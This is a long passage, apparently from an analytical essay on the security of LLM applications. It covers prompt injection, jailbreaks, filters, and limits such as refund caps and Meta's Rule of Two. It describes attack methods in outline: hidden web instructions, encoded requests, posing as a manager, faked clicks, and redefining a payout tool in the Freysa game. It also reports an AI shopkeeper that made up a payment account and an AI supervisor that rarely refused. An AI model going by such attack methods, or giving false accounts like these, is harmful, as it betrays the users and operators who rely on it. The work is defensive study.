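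Before the model had produced any output, the degree of confusion predicted whether an attack would succeed. This rules out the possibility that the probes merely detect a model that has already begun to comply, but it does not prove that the confusion causes the attack to succeed.

If models do judge authorship by style, an application can be reliable and still vulnerable to manipulation. In ordinary use, text that sounds like the user nearly always comes from the user, so a model could rely on style for years with hardly a mistake, and then be wrong every time somebody imitates the user on purpose. Those who hold that manipulation exploits ordinary errors can rightly reply that mistaking an email for the user is also an error, and that developers can train against it. But the wording alone doesn't make it an error, since a stranger can attack with the same sentence the user would type as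 an instruction. A low error rate on honest text is therefore weak evidence about how the model handles attacks.

In Willison's first examples, the attacker wrote to the application directly. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that an attacker needs no access to it, and introduced the term indirect prompt injection. They demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications. Bing Chat could read the page open in the user's browser, and invisible text on that page changed what it did. They listed possible results including stolen data, fraud, slanted summaries, and messages that spread between email assistants like a computer worm.

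Greshake and colleagues compared reading untrusted text to running a stranger's program. The comparison understates the problem in one respect. A programmer has to spell out every step, but they observed that an attacker might only need to state a goal and let the model work out the details. The skill that makes an agent useful then also helps the attacker. Their paper demonstrates attacks but reports no success rates. It also mentions that retrieved content had already provoked hostile replies from chatbots with no attacker involved.

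### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison chose the name because the attack resembles SQL injection, an attack on databases that dates from the 1990s. SQL is a language programs use to give commands to a database. Suppose a website looks up customers by taking whatever name a visitor types and pasting it into an SQL command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can change the command, and may be able to read or delete the whole database.

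Programmers can prevent this completely with parameterised queries. The programmer writes the command in advance with a blank in it, and the database receives the visitor's text separately, as a value for the blank. If the visitor types a valid command, the database searches for a customer with that text as their name instead of running it.

Willison hoped for something similar in language models, with one field for instructions and another for data. One OpenAI model already had two such fields, but instructions placed in the data field still worked. In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) admitted knowing how to beat SQL injection but having "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". By April 2023, Willison thought that strictly separating instructions from data was extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, with the way these models were then designed.

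The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published a fuller version of this argument in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, warns that the resemblance between the two attacks misleads experienced engineers. A database treats commands and stored values differently, so a programmer can enforce the difference. Inside a language model, "there is only ever ‘next token’". Developers can mark the data, scan it for attacks or train a model to prefer the operator's instructions, but all of these methods add a distinction that the technology itself lacks. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is.

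That is a prediction about current technology, and nobody has proved it. The nature of the work is a further reason to expect trouble. A database doesn't need to understand a customer's name, but a model that scores job applications has to read each CV and let the contents affect the score. David C gives the example of a candidate who hides an instruction to approve the application. Even if every hidden instruction were removed, the candidate could still exaggerate, and no formal rule separates a persuasive claim from a command. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case in which the text of a hotel listing makes an agent recommend that hotel. The agent only gives the recommendation the user asked for, so none of its actions would look out of place.

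A complete remedy also takes time to work. According to David C, SQL injection peaked around 2010, more than a decade after its discovery, because so many websites had adopted databases without protecting them. It became rare only after years of breaches led to better default settings. Operators are now adding language models to most kinds of software, and they have no equivalent of the parameterised query to adopt later.

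### The confused deputy

David C recommends comparing prompt injection to a different flaw, the confused deputy, in which a program uses its own powers on behalf of the wrong person. Malwarebytes applied the same term to the Instagram thefts.

An office archive program might be able to open every file and email copies to staff who ask. A junior employee who lacks permission to open the payroll file asks the program for it. If the program checks only its own permission, it sends the copy. By the usual measures of reliability it has done well, since it found the right document and delivered it promptly to the person who asked. The remedy is to check the employee's permission as well as the program's.

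Agents can have this flaw in their ordinary code. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a case in Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Anthropic's model work in a user's browser. Researchers at Manifold Security found that the extension started any of nine built-in tasks when it registered a click, without checking that a person had made it. Another extension could fake the click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. If the user had allowed Claude to act without asking, this happened silently. A model that carried out the task flawlessly would have made the attack more successful. But the check was missing from ordinary software, which can be made to distinguish a real click from a fake one.

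David C argues that a language model is more vulnerable than such a program because it is "inherently confusable". The archive program can identify who is asking from a login record that the employee cannot edit, but a model has to infer on whose behalf a request is made, using text that the attacker helped to write. By this argument, the operator should design the system assuming that an injection could give an attacker direct use of every tool the model can call.

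### Why safety training leaves room for jailbreaks

The comparison with databases does not explain jailbreaks, because the person who types a jailbreak really is the user. The model can identify the user correctly and still give an answer that its developer trained it to withhold. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two causes of jailbreaks. It also distinguishes them from the adversarial examples that fool image classifiers. An attacker who changes a picture wants the classifier to make a mistake, whereas someone who asks for a drug recipe wants a correct answer and is exploiting the model's ability to give one.

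Models are open to manipulation partly because developers train them towards competing objectives. A model first learns to continue text plausibly, then to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Even the safety stage may penalise drifting too far from the original model, which gives up some safety to preserve fluency and general skill. An attacker can therefore add harmless-looking demands about the form of the answer, so that refusing would conflict with the model's other objectives. Once the model has begun to comply, stopping abruptly would be an unlikely continuation of the text.

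Wei and colleagues checked that the particular demands in these attacks mattered. One attack of this type got GPT-4 to answer 22 percent of the harmful requests, but only 6 percent when they replaced its key phrase with a neutral greeting. Another attack's success rate fell from 25 percent to zero when they reversed its instructions.

The other cause is *mismatched generalization*. A model learns its general abilities from a large and varied body of text, but developers train it for safety on far fewer examples. The model may therefore understand a request in an unusual form, such as encoded text, without having learned to refuse harmful requests in that form. GPT-4 answered 34 percent of harmful requests in one encoding, while the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3 percent, mostly because it could not read them.

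The main experiment used 32 harmful requests from the safety tests that OpenAI and Anthropic had run on their own models. The table shows the share that received an on-topic answer in 2023.

| Form of the request | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| Encoded request | 34% | 38% |
| Best single combination of techniques | 94% | 84% |
| At least one success among 28 attacks | 100% | 100% |

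Claude v1.3 refused all 32 requests when they were put plainly, so someone who tested it only that way would have found it perfectly reliable. Yet every request succeeded in some other form. The researchers had switched off random sampling, so luck explains little of this. They then tried their three best attacks on 317 more requests that neither GPT-4 nor Claude would answer when asked plainly. At least one of the three worked on 96 percent of these requests with GPT-4 and 99 percent with Claude. The graders checked only whether an answer was on topic, not whether it was accurate. The evidence for the two causes is indirect, because neither company had published its training methods.

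Both models are long obsolete, but the reasoning about remedies does not depend on them. Claude v1.3 resisted every attack based on role play, probably because Anthropic had trained it against those, and it also refused a harmless request framed the same way. It gained no protection against other kinds of attack. Wei and colleagues argued that larger models would not solve the problem either. Competing objectives come from what developers train a model to do, and a more capable model understands more forms of request that safety training has to cover. They concluded that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a simple filter cannot block a coded request that it cannot decode.

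Mismatched generalization looks much like unreliability. A model that refuses a request in one form and grants it in another is inconsistent, and Rabanser and colleagues count sensitivity to rewording as a lack of robustness. But they reworded tasks in ways that an ordinary customer might, which wouldn't include writing them in code. A model could score perfectly on such a test and still be vulnerable to requests in unusual forms. Competing objectives fit the idea of unreliability less well, because training a model to follow instructions more dependably may strengthen the tendency that the attacker exploits.

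Later researchers have mostly refined these two causes. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) relates them to the domains of language that each stage of training covers. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) supports mismatched generalization with a test of compound attacks, which can succeed by combining techniques that a model resists individually. Blocking each known technique separately therefore does not cover the combinations, which are far more numerous.

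*SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey that now covers 272 studies, lists nine kinds of weakness. Some, such as poor safety coverage of unusual formats, closely resemble the original two. Others go beyond them, including susceptibility to emotional appeals and claims of authority, weaker safeguards on tool calls than on chat replies, and obedience to instructions regardless of who wrote them, which is the basis of prompt injection. Hong and colleagues caution that their categories do not establish what causes an attack to work.

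### An early finding about capability

More capable agents were generally no harder to hijack in AgentDojo, a 2024 test by Debenedetti and colleagues. The test gives an agent 97 ordinary tasks in office work, team chat, travel and banking. It combines these with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases, and places the attacker's instructions in material that the agent reads while it works. Among ten models of that period, those that completed more of the ordinary tasks also tended to carry out the attacker's goal in more of the test cases.

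Incompetence gave weak agents some protection, which developers remove whenever they improve a model. A weak model often failed at the attacker's task even after accepting the instruction, just as it often failed at the user's. GPT-4o, one of the two most capable models, never completed a goal that required it both to book an expensive hotel and to email out the user's personal details, and it often managed only one of the two. But in the team-chat tasks, where attackers controlled much of what the agent read, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in 92 percent of cases.

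Hong and colleagues found the same effect in jailbreaks. They compared six commercial models with five smaller ones that anyone can download. In 20.3 percent of cases, the small models answered a harmful request when asked plainly but gave no harmful answer after an attack had rewritten it, compared with 4.2 percent for the commercial models. Sometimes the small models could not understand the rewritten request, so a low attack success rate does not necessarily mean that a model is safe.

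The AgentDojo result applies to the models of its time, and it had exceptions even among them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most capable model in the test, offered a better balance of usefulness and security than GPT-4o. More capable models were also better at finishing the user's task while under attack, which is a form of robustness. Attack success rates on some newer models, such as Claude Opus 5, are far lower. The result still shows that a more capable model can be easier to hijack, so developers have to measure capability and resistance to hijacking separately.

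### Whether stopping 99 percent of attacks is enough

Operators often respond to these attacks with a filter, usually another model that looks for suspicious text. Willison (2022) argued in *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI* that a defence that works 99 percent of the time "is no good", because attackers will look for the remaining 1 percent until they find it. Willison later called a 99 percent filter "effectively worthless" in comments on *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, Google's account of its own testing, because a single successful leak exposes the user's data. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison adds that the 95 percent some vendors advertise would be a failing grade in web security.

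People regularly object that no security measure works every time. Willison (2025) replied that parameterised queries do if programmers apply them correctly, and that mistakes in applying them have a known fix. This is right about SQL injection, but many other security measures are useful even though they sometimes fail. Banks tolerate some card fraud, and spam filters miss some spam. Willison had conceded in 2022 that 95 percent effectiveness might be good enough for some applications, and that it matters little if a user types something malicious and gets a strange answer that only they see.

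A better objection is that failed attempts may expose an attack. David C expects attackers to need several tries to refine one, and advises operators to log failed tool calls, which may reveal an attack while it is still in preparation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, OpenAI similarly hopes to reduce the harm by finding new attacks early and responding quickly. The company compares prompt injection to online scams, which nobody has eliminated either. The Decoder replied that scams exploit human weaknesses, whereas prompt injection is a technical fault that the vendor has to repair. That is a fair point about responsibility, but it does not show that early detection fails.

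A filter that stops 99 percent of manipulation attempts can be useful if the operator also watches for failed attempts. In a simple model, each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the operator notices each failed attempt with probability *d* and shuts the attacker out for good. The attacker's chance of succeeding before being caught is then *p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*). If *p* is 1 percent and the operator notices no failures, an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed. If the operator notices one failure in ten, the chance falls to about 9 percent, and if it notices half of them, to about 2 percent.

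The model holds only if the operator sees the failures, exclusion is permanent and each attempt has an independent chance of success. Attackers can often get round all three. Someone planning to send a malicious email can rehearse on their own account with the same assistant, where the failures look like a user's ordinary mail. A customer whom a shop has blocked can often open a new account. And a filter that misses 1 percent of *wordings* may miss the same wording every time, so the first attacker to find it can pass it on, as the cash-machine thief did with his trick and the Instagram hackers did with their video. Watching for failures gives no protection against people who start with a method that works. To catch them, the operator has to detect successful attacks, which took Meta more than six weeks at Instagram.

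## The view that the application's powers must be limited because some manipulation will succeed

Filters miss some attacks, and an operator may take weeks to notice a successful one. The operator can still limit in advance the damage such an attack can do. Proponents of this approach want ordinary software to restrict the application's actions, however well the model behaves. They don't have to settle whether attackers exploit everyday errors or a separate flaw, because a restriction such as a cap on refunds holds in either case.

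### An employee whom customers will sometimes deceive

The main statement of this view is OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), which compares an agent to a support worker who can give customers refunds and gift cards. The worker acts for an employer but deals with outsiders all day, and some of them falsely claim that a refund never arrived or threaten harm unless the worker pays. The employer sets rules but expects some customers to get around them, so it also uses software that limits how much a customer can receive and flags likely phishing emails.

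OpenAI drew this comparison after seeing attacks change. Early attackers could put a direct instruction in a Wikipedia article, and models often obeyed it. As models became better at ignoring such instructions, attackers began to work more like con artists. In one attack that outside researchers reported in 2025, the email read like a colleague's follow-up to a meeting. It included several routine tasks, a request to submit an employee's details to an outside system, and a claim that the assistant had permission to do so. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails.

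Some vendors recommend an "AI firewall", which classifies incoming text as malicious or harmless. OpenAI argues that these systems usually miss fully developed attacks, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, and the classifier often lacks the necessary context. For example, an honest customer and a thief can send a refund desk the same message saying that a parcel never arrived. Telling them apart requires the courier's records, so no classifier that sees only the message can do it.

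The comparison is less apt for crude attacks, since people seldom have an honest reason to put invisible orders to an AI agent in a web page. It seems right for plausible attacks, and it implies that some manipulation requires no defect in the model, since a careful human clerk without the courier's records would pay the thief too.

A limit in software works even if nobody recognises the lie. It is also much easier to test, because a programmer can check that a payment function rejects every amount above $50, but nobody can check every message a customer might write. Such code can still contain bugs, as Meta's account-recovery check did.

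### Sources and sinks

OpenAI combines the comparison with source-and-sink analysis, an older method in software security. A *source* is a way for an attacker to influence the system, such as a web page that the agent reads. A *sink* is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to an outsider. An attacker needs both. If a stranger's email tricks an agent into forwarding them a bank statement, the email is the source and the tool that sends mail is the sink. Without that tool, the agent might still write a misleading summary, but it couldn't send the statement to anyone.

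Operators often cannot remove the source. A support agent, for instance, has to read what customers write. They can do more about the sink. Most attacks that OpenAI sees against ChatGPT try to get secret information out of a conversation and send it to a third party. In most cases that the company knows of, the model refuses. For the rest, OpenAI built a check called Safe Url, which still applies when an attacker has completely deceived the model. It looks for information from the conversation in what the agent is about to transmit, for example when the agent opens a link. If it finds any, it either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way.

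OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026), a guide for companies, defines two terms that operators can use to compare designs. An agent's *effective blast radius* is the harm that remains possible after the operator's controls are applied. The agent's *maximum completed effect* is the most consequential thing it can do before another independent decision is required. Suppose an agent reads customers' cases and drafts replies, and a person must approve each reply. The approval step limits what the agent can send, but it cannot undo the agent's access to sensitive records it has already read or stop them from leaking by another permitted route. The operator therefore has to restrict what the agent reads as well as what it sends.

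### A refund cap in figures

In an invented example, a shop's LLM assistant receives 10,000 dishonest refund requests in a year, for an average of $400 each, and wrongly grants 1 percent of them, or 100. Without a cap, the shop loses $40,000. If the payment software limits the assistant to $50 per request, the shop loses at most $5,000.

The shop could save the same amount by making the assistant eight times harder to deceive, so that it granted only 0.125 percent of the requests. But the shop would then depend on an estimate of a rate that attackers are trying to raise. The cap also protects the shop if attackers change what they ask for, as the table shows.

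| 10,000 dishonest requests (invented figures) | Loss without a cap | Loss with a $50 cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1% succeed, $400 each | $40,000 | $5,000 |
| 1% succeed, $2,000 each | $200,000 | $5,000 |
| All succeed, $400 each | $4,000,000 | $500,000 |

The cap may also discourage attempts. At a 1 percent success rate, a $400 request is worth $4 to the thief on average, and a $50 request is worth 50 cents. If each attempt requires a new account that costs a dollar to set up, $50 requests lose money on average.

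The $5,000 does not account for the honest customer who is owed $400 and now has to wait for a member of staff, or for the thieves who will lie to the staff too. The shop also has to apply the cap to each order or customer, since otherwise a thief could collect $400 in eight instalments.

A limit on the amount does not prevent every kind of harm either. In OpenAI's August guide, an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so work can continue. The supplier and price are within the permitted limits, but renewal commits the company to a contract nobody asked the agent to sign. An employee would probably refer the decision to someone else, and conventional software would stop because the case fell outside its rules. OpenAI therefore recommends limiting an agent's authority to the task at hand, requiring separate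 approval for new commitments, and enforcing payment thresholds close to the point of payment.

Nobody attacks the agent in this example, but the approval step would stop the renewal whether the agent had misjudged its task or a fraudulent supplier had talked it into signing. That it works in both cases is a large part of the appeal of such limits.

### Two rules of thumb

In June 2025, Willison proposed a simpler test, which is to check whether an agent combines private data, untrusted content and outward communication, the "lethal trifecta". An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, find the user's private data and send it to the attacker. A single tool may provide all three. A tool for the code-hosting site GitHub, for example, could read public messages that anyone could write, open private code and publish changes where outsiders could see them.

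Vendors had promptly blocked most of the attacks Willison had collected, usually by closing the route through which data left. They cannot do this for users who connect tools from different suppliers, since each tool may be harmless until someone adds the others. Willison advises those users to avoid the combination. He wrote that September that outward communication is generally the easiest of the three to remove, though it can take many forms. Even loading an image from a website can send data to the site's owner.

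Willison's test covers only the theft of data. The thief at the refund desk wants money, and the assistant can pay without revealing anything private. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published in October, covers both kinds of harm. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta advises, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
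- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent should not work autonomously. A person should approve its actions, or the operator should have another reliable way of validating them. Meta drew on Willison's test and on a rule for programmers working on Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google Chrome is based. According to Willison (2025), the Chromium rule dates from 2019 and lets code combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege (*Chromium Docs*).

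Meta applied its rule to three imaginary agents:

| Agent | What the operator restricts | How |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant that searches the web and holds a customer's details | Actions and outward communication | A person confirms every booking or payment, and the agent opens only web addresses that trusted sources have supplied |
| Research assistant that browses and fills in forms | Private data | The browser runs in isolation, without the user's logged-in accounts |
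| Coding agent that changes a company's live systems | Untrustworthy input | Software filters what the agent reads according to who wrote it |

An agent can also change its configuration during a session. It might start by researching on the open web without access to private data, then gain access to internal systems after the software permanently cuts off its outward communication. Even if the agent read a malicious instruction on the web, it can no longer send anything out.

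Meta's diagram originally labelled every combination of two properties "safe". Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, liked the rule but objected that an agent without private data can still do harm if it reads untrusted text and can change things. For example, Twitter users persuaded the recruitment bot to threaten the president in 2022, although it only read strangers' posts and replied to them. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, answered that "sensitive systems" includes any system that matters to the user's security, so an agent without access to them can affect nothing important. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk".

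The answer preserves the rule but makes it harder to apply, because the operator has to judge which systems matter. A shop's payment system surely does, so the refund assistant has all three properties and needs supervision or validation under Meta's rule. A $50 cap validates the amount of a refund but not the reason for it, so it is debatable whether the cap satisfies the rule. Counting properties helps the operator notice a dangerous design, but the operator still has to work out the possible loss.

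Meta warns that its rule does not address an agent's own mistakes or hallucinations. A coding agent that reads only trusted material complies with the rule and can still delete a database by accident.

### Models as insiders

Corporate security teams use the term "insider risk" for the danger from people who already have legitimate access. In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, applied the term to AI models in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*. Nadella (2026) argued that models need not be malicious to pose this risk, because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised. Companies have managed powerful employees for decades by establishing who they are, limiting their privileges and logging what they do.

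This is broader than OpenAI's comparison with a support worker, which only covers cases where an outsider lies to the worker. An insider may also go wrong unprompted. Nadella therefore sets aside the problem of giving models the right goals and starts with containment. In his view, the company that uses a model should decide what it can access and do, rather than the model's supplier. He traces this to a security principle from the 1970s that a program must not be able to tamper with the controls on its own permissions.

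The principle is also a reason not to rely on a second model as a guard. Nadella recommends having models test and check each other, but warns that a company can end up with one opaque model watching another. OpenAI's guide similarly allows a reviewing model to recommend human review of a case, but never to be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically.

Nadella adds requirements for the period after a model has been deceived. Each meaningful action should leave a readable record that nobody can alter, so that investigators don't have to rely on the model's own account. An authorised person should be able to stop the model mid-task. When a system fails, its operator should promptly inform those affected and tell the rest of the industry what went wrong. Microsoft sells software for managing identities and access, so it would benefit if companies took this advice,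 but its competitors largely agree with it. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, also recommends limits outside the model's reasoning that no manipulated text can override, in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*.

### One model in millions of conversations

The comparison with employees has a weakness, because a trick that fools one clerk may fail on the next, whereas an application uses the same model in every conversation. If a 1 percent success rate means that one wording in a hundred works every time, thieves who share that wording could soon succeed with every request. In the invented example, the shop would then lose $500,000 even with the $50 cap.

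People also have defences that models lack. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) imagine a customer asking a drive-through worker for the contents of the cash drawer. The worker knows what is normal in the job, senses when something is wrong and can ask the manager. A language model tends to decide on the spot, because developers have trained it to give an answer and to please. Schneier and Raghavan think current models are far more gullible than people, but they admit that people fail too. They describe a man who telephoned fast-food restaurants, posed as a police officer and persuaded managers to strip-search employees.

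OpenAI's reply is that a maximally intelligent model should eventually resist such deception better than a person, though using one may be impractical or too expensive for some applications. That would make the model less gullible, but a deception that did succeed could still work everywhere the model is used.

Using one model everywhere also helps the defender. When OpenAI described its safeguards for the ChatGPT Atlas browser in October 2025, Willison noted that a central provider can watch its entire user base for new attacks and block each one quickly. A shop with 200 clerks, by contrast, may never connect two odd telephone calls. But central monitoring doesn't help the first victims. Willison also noted that a friend who misuses someone's logged-in browser faces social consequences, whereas nobody can hold an AI system accountable.

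Under Nadella's principle of model diversity, no important outcome should depend on a single model, and no model should be the only check on its own work. This would stop a trick that works on only one model, but it gives less protection against errors that models share, like some of those in *Humanity's First Exam*.

A limit on total refunds is a more dependable answer. If the payment software let the assistant refund no more than $1,000 a day to all customers together, the shop would lose at most $42,000 in six weeks, even if every thief knew the working phrase. Thieves could use up the allowance each morning and leave honest customers waiting for staff, but the shop would notice that sooner than small, steady losses. So the objection mainly shows that an operator should set the assistant's limits as if every employee could fall for the same trick on the same day, rather than copy the limits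 it sets for one employee.

### Products that need all three properties

The complaint that the rules exclude the most useful products is harder to answer. An email assistant reads messages from strangers, searches the user's inbox and sends replies, which is why Meta chose one as its main example. People want such products. *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* (Willison, 2026) records that OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that connects to the user's messaging service, had more than 114,000 stars, GitHub's mark of approval, when it was two months old. Schneier and Raghavan expect an agent to be at most two of fast, smart and secure. Their drive-through agent would understand only food orders and pass everything else to a manager, which works for a restaurant but would make a poor personal assistant.

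Meta replies that an operator can narrow a property without removing it. Its email assistant could read only messages from trusted senders, or it could write freely to trusted recipients and ask the user before writing to anyone else. The second design keeps most of the product's value, since people mostly write to people they know. The first can still let an attack through, because an attacker can take over a trusted sender's account, or a trusted colleague can unknowingly forward a malicious message.

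The rule also permits all three properties if a person approves the actions. Meta concedes that this works poorly for some popular uses, such as agents that work in the background, where approval requests would be disruptive or ineffective. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people who click through such requests without reading them create only the illusion of oversight. In a test that Anthropic published, only 13.6 percent of paid developers refused a clearly dangerous command. OpenAI's guide adds that controls that make legitimate work difficult may drive employees to tools with fewer safeguards.

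Another reply is to let users choose how much functionality to give up. In June 2026, OpenAI began offering ChatGPT users Lockdown Mode, which restricts the outgoing network requests that could carry data to an attacker. It does not stop a malicious instruction from reaching the model or distorting an answer. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, described it as a tool for people at higher risk and acknowledged that they would lose some functions. Willison welcomed it because no AI system decides what to block, but concluded that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined data thief.

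Some critics would rather delay the products. In *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025), the security researcher Charlie Eriksen doubted that AI browsers are worth the risk for everyday users until their makers set much clearer boundaries on what the browsers may do and whose instructions they should follow. His position is consistent with the case for limits, because the reasoning that supports a $50 cap on refunds also supports a cap of zero if an operator cannot reduce the possible loss to an acceptable level without ruining the product.

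Anthropic has taken the opposite course with its coding agent, Claude Code. Since August 2026, most Claude Code plans have defaulted to an "auto mode" that approves or blocks actions without asking the user. After a commissioned test in which none of 720 attacks succeeded, an Anthropic engineer wrote that the company should have called its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison agreed that auto mode was better than constant requests for approval, but he wanted more independent confirmation and doubted that it could stop an attack hidden in an ordinary-looking software package. He decided instead to look for productive ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

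## Whether people exploit errors without any special technique

Limiting what an application can do inconveniences honest customers, so an operator will want to know how easily a dishonest one can manipulate the model. If manipulation mostly exploits ordinary errors, people with no technical skill should succeed by bargaining, insisting or lying. Criminals should also be able to profit without contacting the application, by preparing to exploit the errors it tends to make.

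The public record is skewed because pranksters and researchers publish their successes, while customers who have lied to get a refund have good reason to keep quiet. Most of the famous cases are therefore jokes or staged tests.

### A car for a dollar

In December 2023, visitors to the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a car dealership in California, discovered that its sales chatbot would talk about almost anything. The Autopian traced the discovery to Chris White, who posted about it on Mastodon. The chatbot, which ran on ChatGPT, wrote code for the equations of fluid flow. In a long chat with another user, it appeared to recommend a Ford pickup. Neither user needed a trick, since the chatbot answered questions its operator would have wanted it to refuse.

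Others then tried to get lower prices. Colin Fraser posed as a manager at the dealership and told the chatbot what deal to offer. The Decoder reported that this cut the price of a 2020 Chevrolet Trax from $18,633 to $17,300, and that further haggling added a weekend at a luxury resort. Chris Bakke gave the chatbot new rules about how to answer customers, then offered one dollar for a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe. The chatbot accepted and called the deal legally binding.

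Both men gave instructions that only the dealer had the right to give, so both used simple prompt injection. But posing as the manager might also be an ordinary liar's first idea. At this level of skill, it is hard to distinguish exploiting an error from attacking a security flaw.

Nobody got a car, because the Watsonville chatbot had no means of selling one. According to Gizmodo Australia, it did nothing irreversible. Fullpath, which supplied the chatbot to hundreds of dealerships, removed it from the Watsonville site. Futurism noted that the offer was not binding, and Bakke had meant it as a prank. A tribunal did hold Air Canada to its chatbot's wrong statement about refunds, but the customer in that case had sincerely believed the statement.

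As the screenshots spread, people made more than 3,000 attempts to misuse the chatbot in one weekend. Fullpath's chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, said that most had failed, that some users had kept trying for hours and that the chatbot had never disclosed confidential data. Horwitz had a commercial interest in defending the chatbot, and no one has published a count of the successful attempts, so the attack success rate is unknown.

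Motor1's *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots* describes reporters trying the same thing on Ford dealers' chatbots and getting no deal. A chatbot did, however, tell them that a Land Rover Defender might be a good alternative. Recommending a rival's car is an ordinary fault, and it did not help the people trying to manipulate the chatbot, at least on that occasion.

### Discounts from an office shop

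In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Unlike the Watsonville chatbot, which could only talk, Claudius, as the staff nicknamed the model, could search the web for products, email wholesalers, ask Andon Labs employees to restock the shelves, chat with customers and set prices. The money was real, but nearly all the customers worked for Anthropic and knew they were taking part in an experiment.

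In its first report on Claudius, published in June 2025, Anthropic described how employees had talked Claudius into issuing numerous discount codes, which other customers then used to reduce prices they had already been quoted. Claudius also gave some goods away. When an employee questioned the point of a staff discount in a shop where almost every customer was staff, Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish the codes, but it was offering them again within days. Over about a month, the value of the business fell from around $1,000 to under $800.

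The steepest part of that fall came not from haggling but from metal cubes, a craze among the staff, which Claudius had bought in large numbers and priced below what it had paid. It often quoted prices without looking up the cost, and for a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. A shopkeeper that sets loss-making prices unprompted will presumably also set them when a customer simply asks, so this case fits the first view better than the Chevrolet case does. Anthropic blamed a lack of suitable tools and a training process that had made the model too accommodating.

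The second report, in December 2025, describes the shop after Anthropic changed nearly all of its setup. Claudius ran on newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It was given a system for keeping customer records, better web search, and a procedure that made it check costs and delivery times before quoting them. A second AI agent became its chief executive. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, the shop turned a profit, though customers could still manipulate it.

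Discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half, but refunds and store credits, which cost the shop at least as much as discounts, went up. The AI chief executive probably contributed little to the reductions, because it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic thought the mandatory checks had helped more. This supports Nadella's warning about using one model to monitor another, particularly when both have been trained to be agreeable.

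We would expect this outcome if the first view is right, since the changes that stopped Claudius from underpricing its goods by accident also made it harder to talk into underpricing them. But Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the procedures together, so the experiment can't show which of these changes mattered. Claudius also still made mistakes. When a customer reported shoplifting, it offered them a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, although no one had set out to get it to break employment law.

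### A contest with a prize

Anthropic's employees had little to gain beyond cheap snacks. Freysa, a game that opened on November 22, 2024, offered a much larger incentive. Anyone could pay to send a message to an AI agent that guarded a pool of cryptocurrency and had a tool for paying it out. Whoever persuaded the agent to release the money could keep it. The fees went towards the prize, and each message cost more than the last.

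The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'* reports that one player won $47,316 from the AI agent Freysa after 195 players had sent 482 messages. The winner got Freysa to treat its payout tool as also the right tool for accepting incoming money, then offered it a donation.

One success in 482 messages is a rate of about 0.2 percent per attempt. This is only a rough guide to Freysa's weakness, because the game stopped at the first success and players could learn as they went. In *0xfreysa/agent*, Willison noted that the organisers had published both the system prompt and the source code, which made the contest fairer than those that keep the prompt hidden. He considered it in effect a prompt injection challenge. That seems right, and it makes Freysa weak support for the first view, because hundreds of messages failed and the one that worked depended on redefining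 a tool.

The last message cost nearly $450, so sending it made sense only for someone who believed it had better than about a 1 in 105 chance of winning. A shop's support agent charges nothing per message, so a customer can make 482 attempts for free unless the operator limits them.

Whether anyone suffered a loss depends on how one counts the players' fees. An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Bot Freysa Manipulated to Transfer $47K Prize Pool* (2024), classes the payout as an unauthorised transfer and a realised harm to property. This stretches the word "unauthorised", since the purpose of the game was to obtain that transfer. Only the other players lost money, and they had bought their messages knowing that they might get nothing.

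### Airline passengers who insist or lie

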